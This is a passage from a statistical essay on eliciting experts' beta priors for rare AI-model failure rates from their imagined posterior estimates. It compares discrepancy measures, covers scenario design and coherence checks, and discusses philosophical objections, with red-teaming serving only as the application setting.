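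Those questions are about the next toss, not the tack's long-run rate. The wording matters here because the method needs the posterior mean, which is exactly the probability that the next test fails. An expert asked for a "best estimate" of the failure rate might give the median instead. For Beta(1, 999) the median is 1 in 1,441, and after 1,000 clean tests it is 1 in 2,884. Medians for this prior also lie on a straight line, so the fit would look perfect. The analyst would recover the right prior strength but estimate a as 0.69 instead of 1, and would therefore expect 31% fewer failures than the expert does.

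Asking the expert for the most likely rate would be a worse problem, because Beta(1, 999) still peaks at zero after any clean run. Some evidence suggests not relying on the mode even for ordinary proportions. *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* (Gavasakar, 1988) simulated experts who make errors and found that a method based on posterior modes appeared more sensitive to those errors than one based on Good's imaginary results.

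### Fitting eight answers

Real answers will not lie exactly on a line. Suppose the same expert considers eight scenarios and gives the rounded answers in the second column below. Most of these invented answers are close to what Beta(1, 999) implies. The other columns show the posterior means from two fitted priors. One prior minimizes the RMSD between the answers and the posterior means, as Ouyang and colleagues defined it. The other minimizes the RMSD between their logarithms.

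| Imagined result | Expert's answer | Fit to probabilities | Fit to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 860 | 1 in 890 |
| 0 failures in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,030 | 1 in 990 |
| 0 failures in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,580 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 0 failures in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 18,100 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0 failures in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 173,000 | 1 in 102,000 |
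| 1 failure in 1,000 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 940 |
| 1 failure in 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 6,650 | 1 in 5,460 |
| 3 failures in 1,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 470 |

The fit to logarithms gives Beta(0.99, 880), which is close to the prior that produced the answers. The fit to probabilities gives Beta(0.58, 497), which has little more than half the strength. The second fit is least accurate for the two longest clean runs, the results a developer would most like to see before a release. After 100,000 clean tests, the expert would expect 10 failures in a million uses, but the prior fitted to probabilities gives about 6.

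The RMSD of that fit is only 0.000108, but this is larger than the expert's whole estimate for either of the two longest runs. The row for 100,000 clean tests contributes 0.02% of the total squared discrepancy, so fitting it more closely would have barely reduced the total.

### Which errors count as large

Plain RMSD works poorly for rare failures because it measures errors by subtraction. An expert who says 1 in 10,000 where the prior implies 1 in 100,000 is off by a factor of ten, but the difference is only 0.00009. An expert who says 1 in 800 where the prior implies 1 in 1,000 is off by only a quarter, but the difference is 0.00025. After squaring, the second error counts almost eight times as much as the first. Subtraction worked in the Walk 'n Watch pilot because a discrepancy of five meters meant much the same whether the expert expected a change of 0 or 20 meters, but failure rates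 can span several powers of ten within one questionnaire.

Ouyang and colleagues left room for another choice, and they say that whether RMSD is the best measure needs further study. The obvious candidate for failure rates is

log RMSD = √[(1/K) × Σ(ln answer − ln posterior mean)²]

This treats the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 the same as the difference between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. It is 0.105 for the fit in the last column of the table, so a typical answer is off by about 11% (e^0.105 ≈ 1.11). An expert could understand that figure as feedback, along with the fact that their answers are worth about 880 tests. Bousquet (2010), who worked on the reliability of industrial equipment at the French utility EDF, also expressed an expert's information as a virtual sample size in *Elicitation of Weibull priors*, partly because decision-makers can compare it directly with the amount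 of real data.

Suppose the expert overlooks a zero and answers 1 in 10,000 for the run of 100,000 clean tests. The plain RMSD rises from 0.000108 to 0.000113 and the fitted prior barely changes, so nobody would notice the mistake. But the log RMSD rises from 0.105 to 0.62, which corresponds to a typical error of 86%.

But the bad answer also distorts the logarithmic fit, raising the prior strength from about 880 tests to about 3,000. Dropping that answer returns the strength to about 870. On this scale, an analyst should therefore refit the prior with each answer left out in turn, and ask the expert again about any answer that changes the result a lot. In the pilot, expert 9's answer of −40 meters produced a poor RMSD but barely affected the prior. With logarithms and a wide range of test counts, one mistaken answer can produce a poor RMSD and also change the prior substantially.

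The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is closely related to the logarithm. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (2013) gives two reasons for expressing errors in log-odds. Adding an error directly to a probability can push it below 0 or above 1, and an error of 0.1 seems far more serious for a probability of 0.1 than for one of 0.5. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) similarly argues that people's vagueness about probabilities is more plausibly uniform in log-odds than in the probabilities themselves. Psychologists have often assumed log-odds in models of how the mind represents probabilities, and *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) offers a theoretical justification for that choice. None of this measures the errors experts make about rates like 1 in 10,000.

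For rare failures, the choice between logarithms and log-odds hardly matters. In every row of the table, the two discrepancies differ by less than 0.0004, and the fitted prior is the same to two significant figures. The discrepancies differ much more when failures are common. If the expert says a strong jailbreak will succeed 90% of the time and the fitted value is 99%, the logarithmic discrepancy is only 0.095, about the size of the ordinary noise in the table. The log-odds discrepancy is 2.4, because the model's chance of resisting the attack differs by a factor of ten. Log-odds also give the same result whether the questionnaire counts failures or successes, so they are the safer choice for a questionnaire that mixes ordinary use with strong attacks.

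There is a middle course between subtraction and ratios. Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, ask experts for the probabilities of various observable outcomes and measure the misfit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Bousquet uses the same quantity to measure an expert's incoherence. For a test that can only pass or fail, the divergence between an answer p and a fitted value q is

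p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This divergence is the average evidence that one test would provide against q if p were true. It counts the tenfold error above about five times as much as the 25% error, whereas squared logarithms count it more than 100 times as much. The divergence suits an analyst who cares mostly about differences that testing could reveal. But at a million uses a day after release, a difference that no affordable test would reveal can cause many extra failures, which is a reason to use squared logarithms.

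Ordinary least squares can still work with enough answers when errors are proportional to the true value. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) simulated experts who were wrong by about 10% and used ordinary least squares to fit a normal distribution to their reports. With about 50 reports, the errors in the fitted parameters already followed the bell curve that theory predicts. But a busy red-teamer will not answer 50 questions, and the answers in the table above cover a 250-fold range.

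### Choosing the scenarios

No measure of discrepancy can compensate for uninformative scenarios. For the expert with the Beta(1, 999) prior, 100 clean tests should change the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,100. If the expert instead says 1 in 1,050, the inferred prior strength is 2,000 tests, and if the expert says 1 in 1,200, it is 500. If the expert rounds to 1 in 1,000, as in the table, the estimates before and after the tests are identical, which implies an infinitely strong prior. Garthwaite and Dickey had the same difficulty with chemists who rounded to the nearest gram.

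The formula for the line implies that a small percentage error in the expert's answer after n clean tests causes a percentage error about 1 + (a + b)/n times as large in the inferred strength. For this expert the multiplier is 11 with 100 tests, 2 with 1,000 and 1.1 with 10,000. So after 10,000 clean tests, rounding 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 10,000 only raises the inferred strength from 1,000 to about 1,100.

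Experts will certainly round their answers. *Elicitation of a beta prior for bayesian inference in clinical trials* (2008) notes that medical investigators can seldom specify precisely the quantities used to derive a beta prior, and uses simulations to examine how much the imprecision matters.

An expert may not believe in the very long clean runs that seem to be needed. Under Beta(1, 999), the probability of a clean run is 50% for 1,000 tests, 9% for 10,000 and 1% for 100,000. Halving an expert's estimate takes a clean run of as many tests as the prior strength, and for a rare failure the expert should give such a run a probability of about 1 in 2^a, which is 50% when a is 1 but only 0.1% when a is 10. An expert with a large a is confident that the rate lies in a fairly narrow range, so almost by definition they will find any evidence that could change their mind hard to believe.

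The analyst does not know a beforehand, but can use the expert's first answer to choose the length of the next hypothetical test run. If the expert says 1 in N₀ with no data, the analyst can ask next about N₀ clean tests. The answer should be 1 in N₀(1 + 1/a). If the first answer was 1 in 1,000, the second should be 1 in 2,000 when a is 1, 1 in 1,100 when a is 10, and 1 in 11,000 when a is 0.1. The expert has no good reason to dismiss the scenario, because every prior with a mean of 1 in N₀ gives a clean run of that length a chance of at least about 37%. If the estimate barely moves, the analyst can try a longer run, though this expert may think it far-fetched.

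Some scenarios with failures are more informative. One failure in N₀ tests leaves the estimate at 1 in N₀ under every beta prior with that mean, however weak or strong. The running example therefore returned to 1 in 1,000 after one failure in 1,000 tests regardless of the expert's confidence, so we can't infer that confidence from the result. The question is still useful as a check. The expert in the table answered 1 in 800 to it after saying 1 in 1,000 with no data, and no beta prior can produce both answers. The estimate after three failures in 1,000 tests does reveal the prior's strength. It should be 1 in 500 when a is 1, about 1 in 850 when a is 10 and about 1 in 350 when a is 0.1.

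Failures help most when the expert thinks the rate is far below anything the red team could measure. Take an expert who says 1 in 100,000 with no data, and a red team that can afford 1,000 tests. A clean run would barely change the estimate if a is 1, but one failure in the same 1,000 tests is another matter:

| Answer after 1 failure in 1,000 tests | Inferred a | Inferred prior strength |
|---|---|---|
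| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 tests |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.98 | 98,000 tests |
| 1 in 90,000 | 8.9 | 890,000 tests |

Rounding has little effect on the first two of these. But under Beta(1, 99,999), the chance of a single failure in 1,000 tests is only about 1%. An expert with that prior might suspect that someone had mislabeled a harmless output or tested the wrong version of the model. Their estimate would then stay near 1 in 100,000, and anyone fitting a prior to that answer would mistake their distrust of the test for confidence in the model.

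The Walk 'n Watch questionnaire came close to inviting this by telling experts that they could give little weight to a change that seemed implausibly large and might be mostly noise. Bayes' rule already discounts results from small samples, so this advice could lead an expert to discount them twice. For a failure rate, the scenario could state that two people had checked the failure and confirmed the model version. It could also ask whether the expert believed the result.

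For runs with no failures, *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) instead asks the expert only whether certain "borderline" or "equilibrium" priors are plausible. The expert doesn't have to estimate tiny rates but does have to judge a whole distribution, which Ouyang and colleagues hoped to avoid.

### "1 in N" and zero

Writing answers as "1 in N" makes the arithmetic easier to follow. For an expert with a = 1, every 1,000 clean tests add 1,000 to N. In percentages, the same expert's estimate would fall from 0.1% to 0.05% after 1,000 clean tests and to 0.0091% after a total of 10,000, and the pattern would be hard to spot.

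The wording may also change the answers. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that people saw the same risk as greater when written as "1 in x" than as a percentage. The difference was 30 points in one experiment. The smallest risk in that experiment was 0.1%, and the difference may shrink for smaller ones. Those people were reading risks that someone else had calculated, so an expert who has to produce a number might respond differently.

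A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much estimates of rare events may depend on how the question is asked. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, describes asking several hundred members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten known low probabilities, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million. In a follow-up without the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list.

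It is unclear how much of the fall came from the examples and how much from the change to odds. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about this. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought experts would be less affected because most had already formed a view. Another commenter replied that even an effect hundreds of times smaller would change experts' estimates enormously.

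Each scenario in a questionnaire about test results has to state how many tests there were. Two of the answers in the larger table repeat that number, giving 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean tests and 1 in 100,000 after 100,000. For a long clean run, N is close to n/a, so anyone who repeats the number of tests will appear to have an a of about 1, whatever they believe. To catch this, the analyst could ask in some scenarios how many failures the expert would expect in the next million uses. Someone with the Beta(1, 999) prior should say about 91 after 10,000 clean tests. If the answers in the two formats imply very different priors, the wording is affecting the answers.

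It might be better to estimate a small probability in steps. In a comment on a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Stan Pinsent suggested first asking whether a probability lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrowing the range. This suits a logarithmic measure of discrepancy because each of the initial ranges has the same width on a logarithmic scale.

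It is uncertain whether experts can reliably tell such small numbers apart. According to the institute's post, people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overweight them when asked to think about them. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes a more encouraging finding from Jeffrey Friedman, who studied rounding in geopolitical forecasts and found that forecasters gained the most from precision when describing very small probabilities. But his example of a difference that matters is 5% against 2%, and both of those probabilities are far larger than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

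Some experts will answer "zero" after a long clean run. Plain RMSD barely penalizes this, since zero differs from 1 in 100,000 by only 0.00001, but on a logarithmic scale the discrepancy is infinite. That is appropriate if the expert means exactly zero, because no beta prior has a posterior mean of zero, and someone certain that failures were impossible could not use Bayes' rule to learn from seeing one. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* likewise warns that answering 0 can have drastically different effects from answering 0.01.

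Most people who say "zero" probably mean "too small to bother with". The analyst could replace the zero with a small number, but the result would depend too much on which number they chose. Suppose an expert answers zero after 100,000 clean tests, where the fitted probability is 1 in 102,000. Replacing the zero with 1 in a billion would make the squared logarithmic discrepancy about 16 times as large as replacing it with 1 in a million. Adding a small constant to every probability before taking logarithms has the same problem, because the choice of constant is also arbitrary.

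It is better to ask the expert what they mean. If they say "less than 1 in a million", the analyst can treat that as an upper limit and count a discrepancy only when the fitted value is above it. If they insist on exactly zero, the analyst can ask what their estimate would be if the next test failed. If it would be above zero, they did not mean exactly zero.

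## What coherent answers show and what they do not

An expert's RMSD can stay high after the analyst has dealt with the zeros, and the analyst cannot tell why from the RMSD alone. The answers may contradict one another so badly that no prior could produce them. They may all follow from a single prior that is not a beta prior. Or the expert may hold something close to a beta prior but have given round numbers and made occasional mistakes. The analyst should ask the expert to reconsider the answers in the first case and use a different family of priors in the second, but rounding requires neither.

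### Tests that work for any prior

The analyst can look for contradictions without assuming any particular shape for the prior. It is enough to assume that the tests are independent and share one unknown failure rate. An expert accepts this in effect if they think that the order of the results is irrelevant. The term for such a series is exchangeable, and the theorem in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* is that beliefs about an infinite exchangeable series are always a mixture of beliefs about independent trials. For pass-or-fail tests, that mixture is a prior on the failure rate. (The theorem does not hold for finite series.)

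Let μ be the expert's current estimate, μ_fail their estimate if the next test fails and μ_pass their estimate if it passes. Write E(θ²) for the average of θ² under the expert's current distribution. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each rate by θ after a failure and by 1 − θ after a pass, so

μ_fail = E(θ²)/μ

μ_pass = [μ − E(θ²)]/(1 − μ)

Multiply the first equation by μ and the second by 1 − μ, then add them. The E(θ²) terms cancel:

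μ × μ_fail + (1 − μ) × μ_pass = μ

Since μ is also the probability that the next test fails, the current estimate must be the average of the two possible next estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Philosophers call this kind of requirement a reflection principle. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that a shift from a prior to a set of posteriors can be represented as Bayesian conditioning if and only if they satisfy a general form of that principle.

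The same algebra gives the expert's uncertainty. The variance of the prior is E(θ²) − μ², and E(θ²) is μ × μ_fail, so

variance = μ(μ_fail − μ)

Suppose an expert estimates a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with no data and 1 in 500 if the first test fails. The prior's variance is then one in a million, so its standard deviation is 1 in 1,000. In the previous section, the analyst had to assume a beta prior to infer the expert's confidence. Here, asking about a single failure is enough without that assumption, provided the expert believes the failure is real.

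A variance cannot be negative, so μ_fail is never below μ, and by the averaging rule μ_pass is never above μ. The same holds after each further pass, so a coherent expert's estimate cannot rise as a clean run gets longer. Someone who says 1 in 2,000 after 1,000 clean tests and 1 in 1,500 after 10,000 has contradicted themselves, unless they think the longer run is evidence of a problem with the testing.

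The averaging rule can also expose less obvious contradictions. Suppose the expert who started at 1 in 1,000 would jump to 1 in 10 after a single failure. Under the rule, their estimate after a single pass must then be 1 in 1,110, and further passes cannot raise it. If this expert also says that 100 clean tests would leave them at 1 in 1,000, no prior of any shape fits their answers.

### Allowing for rounding

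Almost everyone would fail these tests if they were applied strictly. The expert with eight answers in the previous section said 1 in 1,000 both with no data and after 100 clean tests. The prior's variance equals (1 − μ)(μ − μ_pass), so if the estimate does not change, the variance must be zero. But someone certain that the rate is 1 in 1,000 would never go down to 1 in 2,000, as this expert did after 1,000 clean tests. No prior therefore fits all eight answers exactly, although Beta(0.99, 880) comes within 18% of each.

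Small contradictions of this sort are normal. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college undergraduates to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students answered coherently, but a computer found coherent probabilities close to their estimates.

The sensible course is to treat each answer as a range, reading "1 in 1,000" as anything from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 830, say, and then look for any prior at all that satisfies every range. This is easier than it sounds. Spread a few hundred possible failure rates θᵢ between 1 in 100 million and 1, and give each an unknown weight wᵢ. A prior with these weights gives an estimate of exactly m after x failures in n tests when

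Σ wᵢ × θᵢ^x × (1 − θᵢ)^(n−x) × (θᵢ − m) = 0

The weights appear only to the first power, so each answer gives a linear condition on them, and each end of a range gives a linear inequality. Standard linear-programming software can determine whether any set of weights satisfies all these conditions.

If the software finds a prior that fits the expert's answers but the best beta prior still fits badly, the beta family is the problem. If it finds none, the expert's answers contradict each other by more than rounding can explain. That could still be a slip, such as a missing zero, and the simplest way to check is to repeat a few scenarios later in a different order. If an expert's two answers to the same question differ by 30%, it is unreasonable to expect a prior to fit their answers to within 10%.

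### Three answers that no beta prior fits

An expert might estimate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with no data, 1 in 2,000 after 1,000 tests without a failure, and 1 in 3,000 after 10,000. The only beta prior that fits the first two answers is Beta(1, 999), which gives 1 in 11,000 for the third. The beta prior that best fits all three answers on a logarithmic scale is roughly Beta(5.2, 6,570), and its estimates typically differ from the expert's by 26%.

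Yet a simple prior fits all three. It puts about 62% of the probability on a failure rate of 1 in 3,000 and about 38% on 1 in 478, which averages to 1 in 1,000. A run of 1,000 clean tests has a 72% chance at the lower rate and a 12% chance at the higher one. Such a run cuts the probability of the higher rate from 38% to about 9%, and the average falls to 1 in 2,000. After 10,000 clean tests, the higher rate is practically ruled out. The estimate then stays at 1 in 3,000 however long the run continues, which would matter to anyone who wanted a lower rate before release.

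This belief is reasonable for an expert who thinks that the developer has either fixed a particular weakness or missed it, and that even a model without the weakness sometimes fails. The beta compromise describes this expert badly. It assigns a probability of about 0.3% to a failure rate of 1 in 478 or higher, while the expert assigns 38%.

Unfortunately, the three answers have another explanation. Suppose the expert really does hold Beta(1, 999) but has little feeling for large samples, and treats 10,000 tests as if there were only 2,000. They too would say 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000. In this case, the beta family is right and the updating is wrong. More clean runs might not separate the two explanations, but a failure would:

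| Result | Two-point prior | Best beta compromise | Beta(1, 999), with 10,000 tests treated as 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,270 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 clean tests | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,470 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 clean tests | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,210 | 1 in 3,000 |
| The very first test fails | 1 in 580 | 1 in 1,070 | 1 in 500 |
| A failure follows 10,000 clean tests | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 2,690 | 1 in 1,500 |

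The last row distinguishes the two experts. The expert with the two-point prior is already confident that the rate is 1 in 3,000, so they attribute the failure to chance and keep their estimate. The expert who neglects sample size doubles theirs. Under other priors that fit the first three answers, the failure could raise the estimate, but only to about 1 in 2,000 at most, according to the same linear-programming search. An answer of 1 in 1,500 would therefore contradict the first three under any prior.

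### A failure rate of exactly zero

Clean runs can also lower an estimate faster than a beta prior allows. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can never fail in the way the test defines, and has a Beta(1, 499) prior on the failure rate if it can. Their estimate with no data is again 1 in 1,000. It falls to about 1 in 6,000 after 1,000 clean tests and 1 in 231,000 after 10,000. The clean tests lower the rate the expert expects if failures are possible, and also raise their probability that failures are impossible. The only beta prior that matches the first two estimates gives about 1 in 51,000 for the third.

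If the test after those 10,000 clean ones fails, this expert's estimate jumps from 1 in 231,000 to 1 in 5,250. Bayes' rule requires exactly this jump, though an analyst who had seen only the clean-run answers might call it an overreaction.

An expert might believe that a language model's rate of some failure is exactly zero, for example because a simple filter always blocks it. Lin discusses a similar problem, in which a scientist asks whether all ravens are black and sees one black raven after another. Lin takes from Shimony a norm called Open-Mindedness, which requires that some possible evidence could raise the probability of each hypothesis under consideration above 50%. No beta prior meets this requirement for the hypothesis that a model never fails. A beta prior spreads its probability smoothly, so any single rate, including zero, has a probability of zero, and no number of clean tests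 can change that. In the example above, the probability of zero failures in a new run of tests rises from 50% to 75% after 1,000 clean tests and to 95% after 10,000, but the probability that the failure rate is exactly zero does not rise at all. An analyst who fits a beta prior therefore rules out "never" from the start, even if the expert takes it seriously.

This also shows that the previous section's expert was less obviously inconsistent than they seemed. They said 1 in 1,000 with no data and 1 in 800 after one failure in 1,000 tests. No beta prior can produce both answers, but a prior with 40% on exactly zero and 60% on Beta(1, 599) does. Only the expert's other answers rule this prior out. After 1,000 clean tests it gives about 1 in 4,400, and the expert said 1 in 2,000.

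### What choosing a beta prior assumes

Statisticians usually justify beta priors by convenience, because updating a beta prior on pass-or-fail data gives another beta distribution. Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, point out that this property, called conjugacy, does not single out the beta family. Multiplying every beta density by the same positive, bounded function and rescaling gives a family that is also closed under updating.

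They show that beta priors can instead be identified by how the posterior mean depends on the number of failures. If this relationship is a straight line for every fixed number of tests, and the prior is not concentrated on a single rate, then the prior must be a beta distribution. The converse also holds, so assuming a beta prior means assuming that each additional failure among a given number of tests raises the expert's estimate by the same amount.

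Experts might well not think like this. With 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 failures in 1,000 tests, the Beta(1, 999) expert's estimates are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 failures per 1,000. The two-point prior gives about 0.50, 1.03, 1.75, 2.03 and 2.08. Under the two-point prior, the second failure raises the estimate sharply because it suggests that the model has the weakness. The fourth barely changes it because the expert is already almost sure of that. A questionnaire that varied only the length of the clean run would miss this pattern, so it would help to include several scenarios with the same number of tests and different numbers of failures.

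Straight-line answers to a real questionnaire do not prove that an expert's prior is a beta distribution. After one test there are only two possible results, and two points always lie on a line, so every prior gives a straight line. For any fixed number of tests n, Diaconis and Ylvisaker note that linearity restricts only the first n + 1 moments of the prior, meaning the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^(n+1). Any other prior that shares these moments with a beta prior gives the same line. The theorem also does not cover answers that are only roughly straight, which are the only kind an analyst will get.

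A similar theorem in the same paper covers the normal priors of the Walk 'n Watch pilot, and it reveals a problem with the feedback there. Ouyang and colleagues told the clinicians that a consistent answer lies between the no-data estimate and the observed change, which is true for a normal prior but not for every prior. Suppose a clinician was 90% sure that outcomes had worsened by 20 meters but saw a 10% chance that new equipment had improved them by 80, for an average of −10. Data showing no change would count heavily against the 80-meter improvement. Even with only 10 patients a year, and as much variation between patients as the pilot's analysis assumed, the clinician's estimate should move to about −18. Under the pilot's rule, that answer would have counted as inconsistent, and a clinician who followed the feedback would have given up a coherent belief.

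### An error that no fit can reveal

Expert 1 in the pilot had a perfect fit, with an RMSD of zero, because they gave the same answer every time. A perfect fit can also mislead in a more damaging way.

Suppose an expert has a Beta(a, b) prior but treats every test as only a fraction α of a test. After x failures in n tests, their estimate is

(a + αx) / (a + b + αn)

Dividing the top and bottom by α gives

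(a/α + x) / (a/α + b/α + n)

This is exactly the posterior mean for someone who has a Beta(a/α, b/α) prior and counts every test in full. The fitted prior therefore reproduces the expert's answer for every possible result, and the RMSD is zero. The fitted mean is also correct, because a and b are both divided by α. But the fitted prior strength is too high by a factor of 1/α.

For example, take an expert with a Beta(1, 999) prior who counts each test as a quarter of a test. They estimate a failure rate of 1 in 1,250 after 1,000 clean tests instead of 1 in 2,000, and 1 in 3,500 after 10,000 instead of 1 in 11,000. The analyst infers Beta(4, 3,996), a prior worth 4,000 tests instead of 1,000. The inferred prior puts 90% of its probability between about 1 in 2,900 and 1 in 520, a much narrower range than the real prior's 1 in 19,500 to 1 in 330. Experiments on belief updating have measured how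 far people discount evidence like this, so this is a practical worry.

The error can make the model look worse or better. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the inferred prior gives a failure rate about three times as high as the real prior does. After 10 failures in 1,000 tests, it gives a rate of 1 in 357, about half the real prior's 1 in 182.

More scenarios without failures will not reveal that an expert is discounting test results, and neither will the tests that work for any prior, because the answers are exactly those of a coherent person with a stronger prior. Scenarios with failures will reveal it if the expert discounts passes but not failures. For example, an expert who gave each pass a quarter of its weight and each failure its full weight would estimate a failure rate of 1 in 625 after one failure in 1,000 tests. The Beta(4, 3,996) prior that fits their answers to the scenarios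 without failures predicts 1 in 1,000, and this mismatch would raise the RMSD.

Even Ouyang and colleagues' litmus test, which checks the computed posterior against the expert's actual belief, may not reveal the error. Suppose 10,000 real tests produce no failures, and the expert discounts this result as they discounted the imagined ones, concluding that the failure rate is 1 in 3,500. The inferred prior also gives 1 in 3,500, so it passes the litmus test even though it is wrong. The expert's real prior would fail because it gives 1 in 11,000.

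The expert may have good reasons for the discount. If many of the tests were minor variations on the same prompt, 1,000 of them might be worth only 250. The expert's estimates are then correct, and the analyst reproduces them exactly by combining the wrong prior with the full number of tests. But the computed posterior is too narrow. After 10,000 clean tests its strength is 14,000 tests, when it should be 3,500, so its standard deviation is about half what it should be. The estimate also goes wrong when the analyst applies the prior to data that should count in full, such as a random sample of real conversations.

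A question that requires no updating can catch the problem. The analyst could ask, before any testing, how likely a clean run of 10,000 tests is. Under the expert's real prior the answer is 9%, but under the inferred one it is 0.7%. The comparison does not even depend on the beta family. The expert said they would still put the rate at 1 in 3,500 after 10,000 clean tests, and since a clean run never raises an estimate, each test along the way must have had at least a 1 in 3,500 chance of failing. So the probability that all 10,000 pass is at most

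(1 − 1/3,500)^10,000 ≈ 6%

An answer of 9% would contradict the others whatever prior the expert holds. The answer is a single probability, like the chance of rain, so experts may find the question manageable, but forecasting a run of 10,000 tests is hard. A mismatch would show an error, but not whether it lay in the forecast or in the updating.

### Whether imagined conclusions may correct a prior

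In the prior-from-posteriors method, an expert whose answers conflict gets a chance to revise them. One objection is that the expert has learned nothing new about the model. According to the rule of conditionalization, people should change their probabilities only in response to evidence, and a table of discrepancies is not evidence about failure rates. On this view, an expert who revises their answers until the RMSD is low has formed a new belief to satisfy the statistician, rather than discovering what they already believed.

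Lin thinks a philosophical version of this objection, the "Stuck with Your Prior" argument, proves too much. If conditionalization always took precedence, a person could never correct a prior that broke any other rule, including the widely accepted one that connects personal probabilities to known physical chances. In Lin's view, conditionalization describes how an ideal reasoner's beliefs fit together over time, not what someone who has already fallen short of that ideal should do next. Lin cites advice from de Finetti and Savage that a person who thinks of a hypothesis they had overlooked should redistribute their probabilities as if they had considered it from the start, even though no new evidence has arrived. A red-teamer is in that position if they realize halfway through the questionnaire that the model might have an undiscovered weakness.

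Lin also distinguishes revising a belief from forming one. People don't need a probability for everything, because coherence only requires that the probabilities they do have could be extended to a complete set. Many experts have probably never considered whether a model's failure rate is nearer 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, so they have no prior on that question to revise. They can form one by thinking about what they would conclude from various results, which Lin considers a proper method. Lin compares conditionalization to a seesaw, since fixing either the prior or the conclusions fixes the other.

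Lin's argument is a good defense of experts who change their answers, but it does not justify everything the method is supposed to do. It starts from norms about what posteriors *ought* to be, such as the requirement that beliefs approach the truth as evidence accumulates. An expert's guess about what they would think after 10,000 clean tests does not have the authority of such a norm. If the guess conflicts with their estimate before testing, coherence requires them to revise one of the two but does not determine which. The best reason for keeping the guess and revising the earlier estimate would be experience. Someone who has watched several models pass their tests and then fail in public may be better at judging what a clean run means than at estimating the failure rate of a model nobody has tested. Many other experts will have no such experience.

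The defense also changes what an elicited prior is. Ouyang and colleagues took poor coherence as a reason to doubt that the first-round priors reflected what the clinicians believed, which assumes that the clinicians already had beliefs to reflect. If experts form their priors while answering, the wording and the feedback partly determine what they come to believe. Ouyang and colleagues worry that experts may cling to their first answers or feel pushed to abandon them. They suggest calling the first answers tentative from the outset and presenting the second round as a chance to check whether those answers captured what the expert believed.

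Goldstein (1997), in *Prior inferences for posterior judgements*, looks for the minimal assumptions of consistency over time that make present statements about future judgments meaningful. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable here, because if an expert's reaction to a real test run with no failures would be unrelated to the reaction they now imagine, their answers carry no information about either the posterior or the prior.

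In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild agrees with subjective Bayesians that a prior should represent a person's own beliefs, but argues that people are often unsure which prior does. His example is a student testing strangely shaped coins of unknown origin. The student can't write down a prior over all possible sequences of tosses, but can say that 101010101010 would be surprising. Lopez-Wild proposes that people list results they would find atypical, in a systematic and ever longer series, and then find every prior that also treats those results as atypical. He proves that at least one such prior always exists. Usually there are many, and someone who can't choose between them can average them into a single prior.

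The three answers in the earlier example likewise narrow down the expert's prior without determining it, so it would be more honest to report several priors that fit than to pick one by assuming a beta distribution. Lopez-Wild does not worry much about the final choice because, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, people whose priors agree about what is possible expect their opinions to merge as data accumulate. That gives little reassurance when failures are rare. The experts with Beta(1, 999) and Beta(1, 99,999) priors agree about what is possible, but they would need 98,000 clean tests before their estimates came within a factor of two of each other.

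Two checks could help show whether feedback uncovers a belief or creates one. If an expert already had a belief and the feedback only helped them express it, the fitted prior should predict their answers to questions not used in the fit, such as the chance of a clean run. The expert should also give similar answers some weeks later, without seeing the table. An expert who had only learned to satisfy the formula would have no reason to answer in either of these ways. The pilot's researchers reported neither check.

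One can also work backwards from a conclusion to a prior without claiming that anyone holds that prior. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes how Good's imaginary results can set bounds on the priors of skeptics and believers who would never agree on one. A red team with 1,000 clean tests could similarly work out what someone must already have believed to conclude that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower. With a beta prior and a = 1, that person must have put the rate at 1 in 9,000 or lower before testing began.

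## Red-teaming results as data

That calculation, like all the others so far, treats each test as an independent, correctly scored draw from one population. The expert and the analyst both have to accept these assumptions. If an expert reads "10,000 tests, no failures" and pictures the same few prompts repeated thousands of times, they will give the result less weight. The analyst will then mistake this for a stronger prior, and the fit may not reveal the error.

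Red-teaming rarely meets these conditions, so a scenario has to spell out much more than the number of tests and failures.

### Which rate the tests measure

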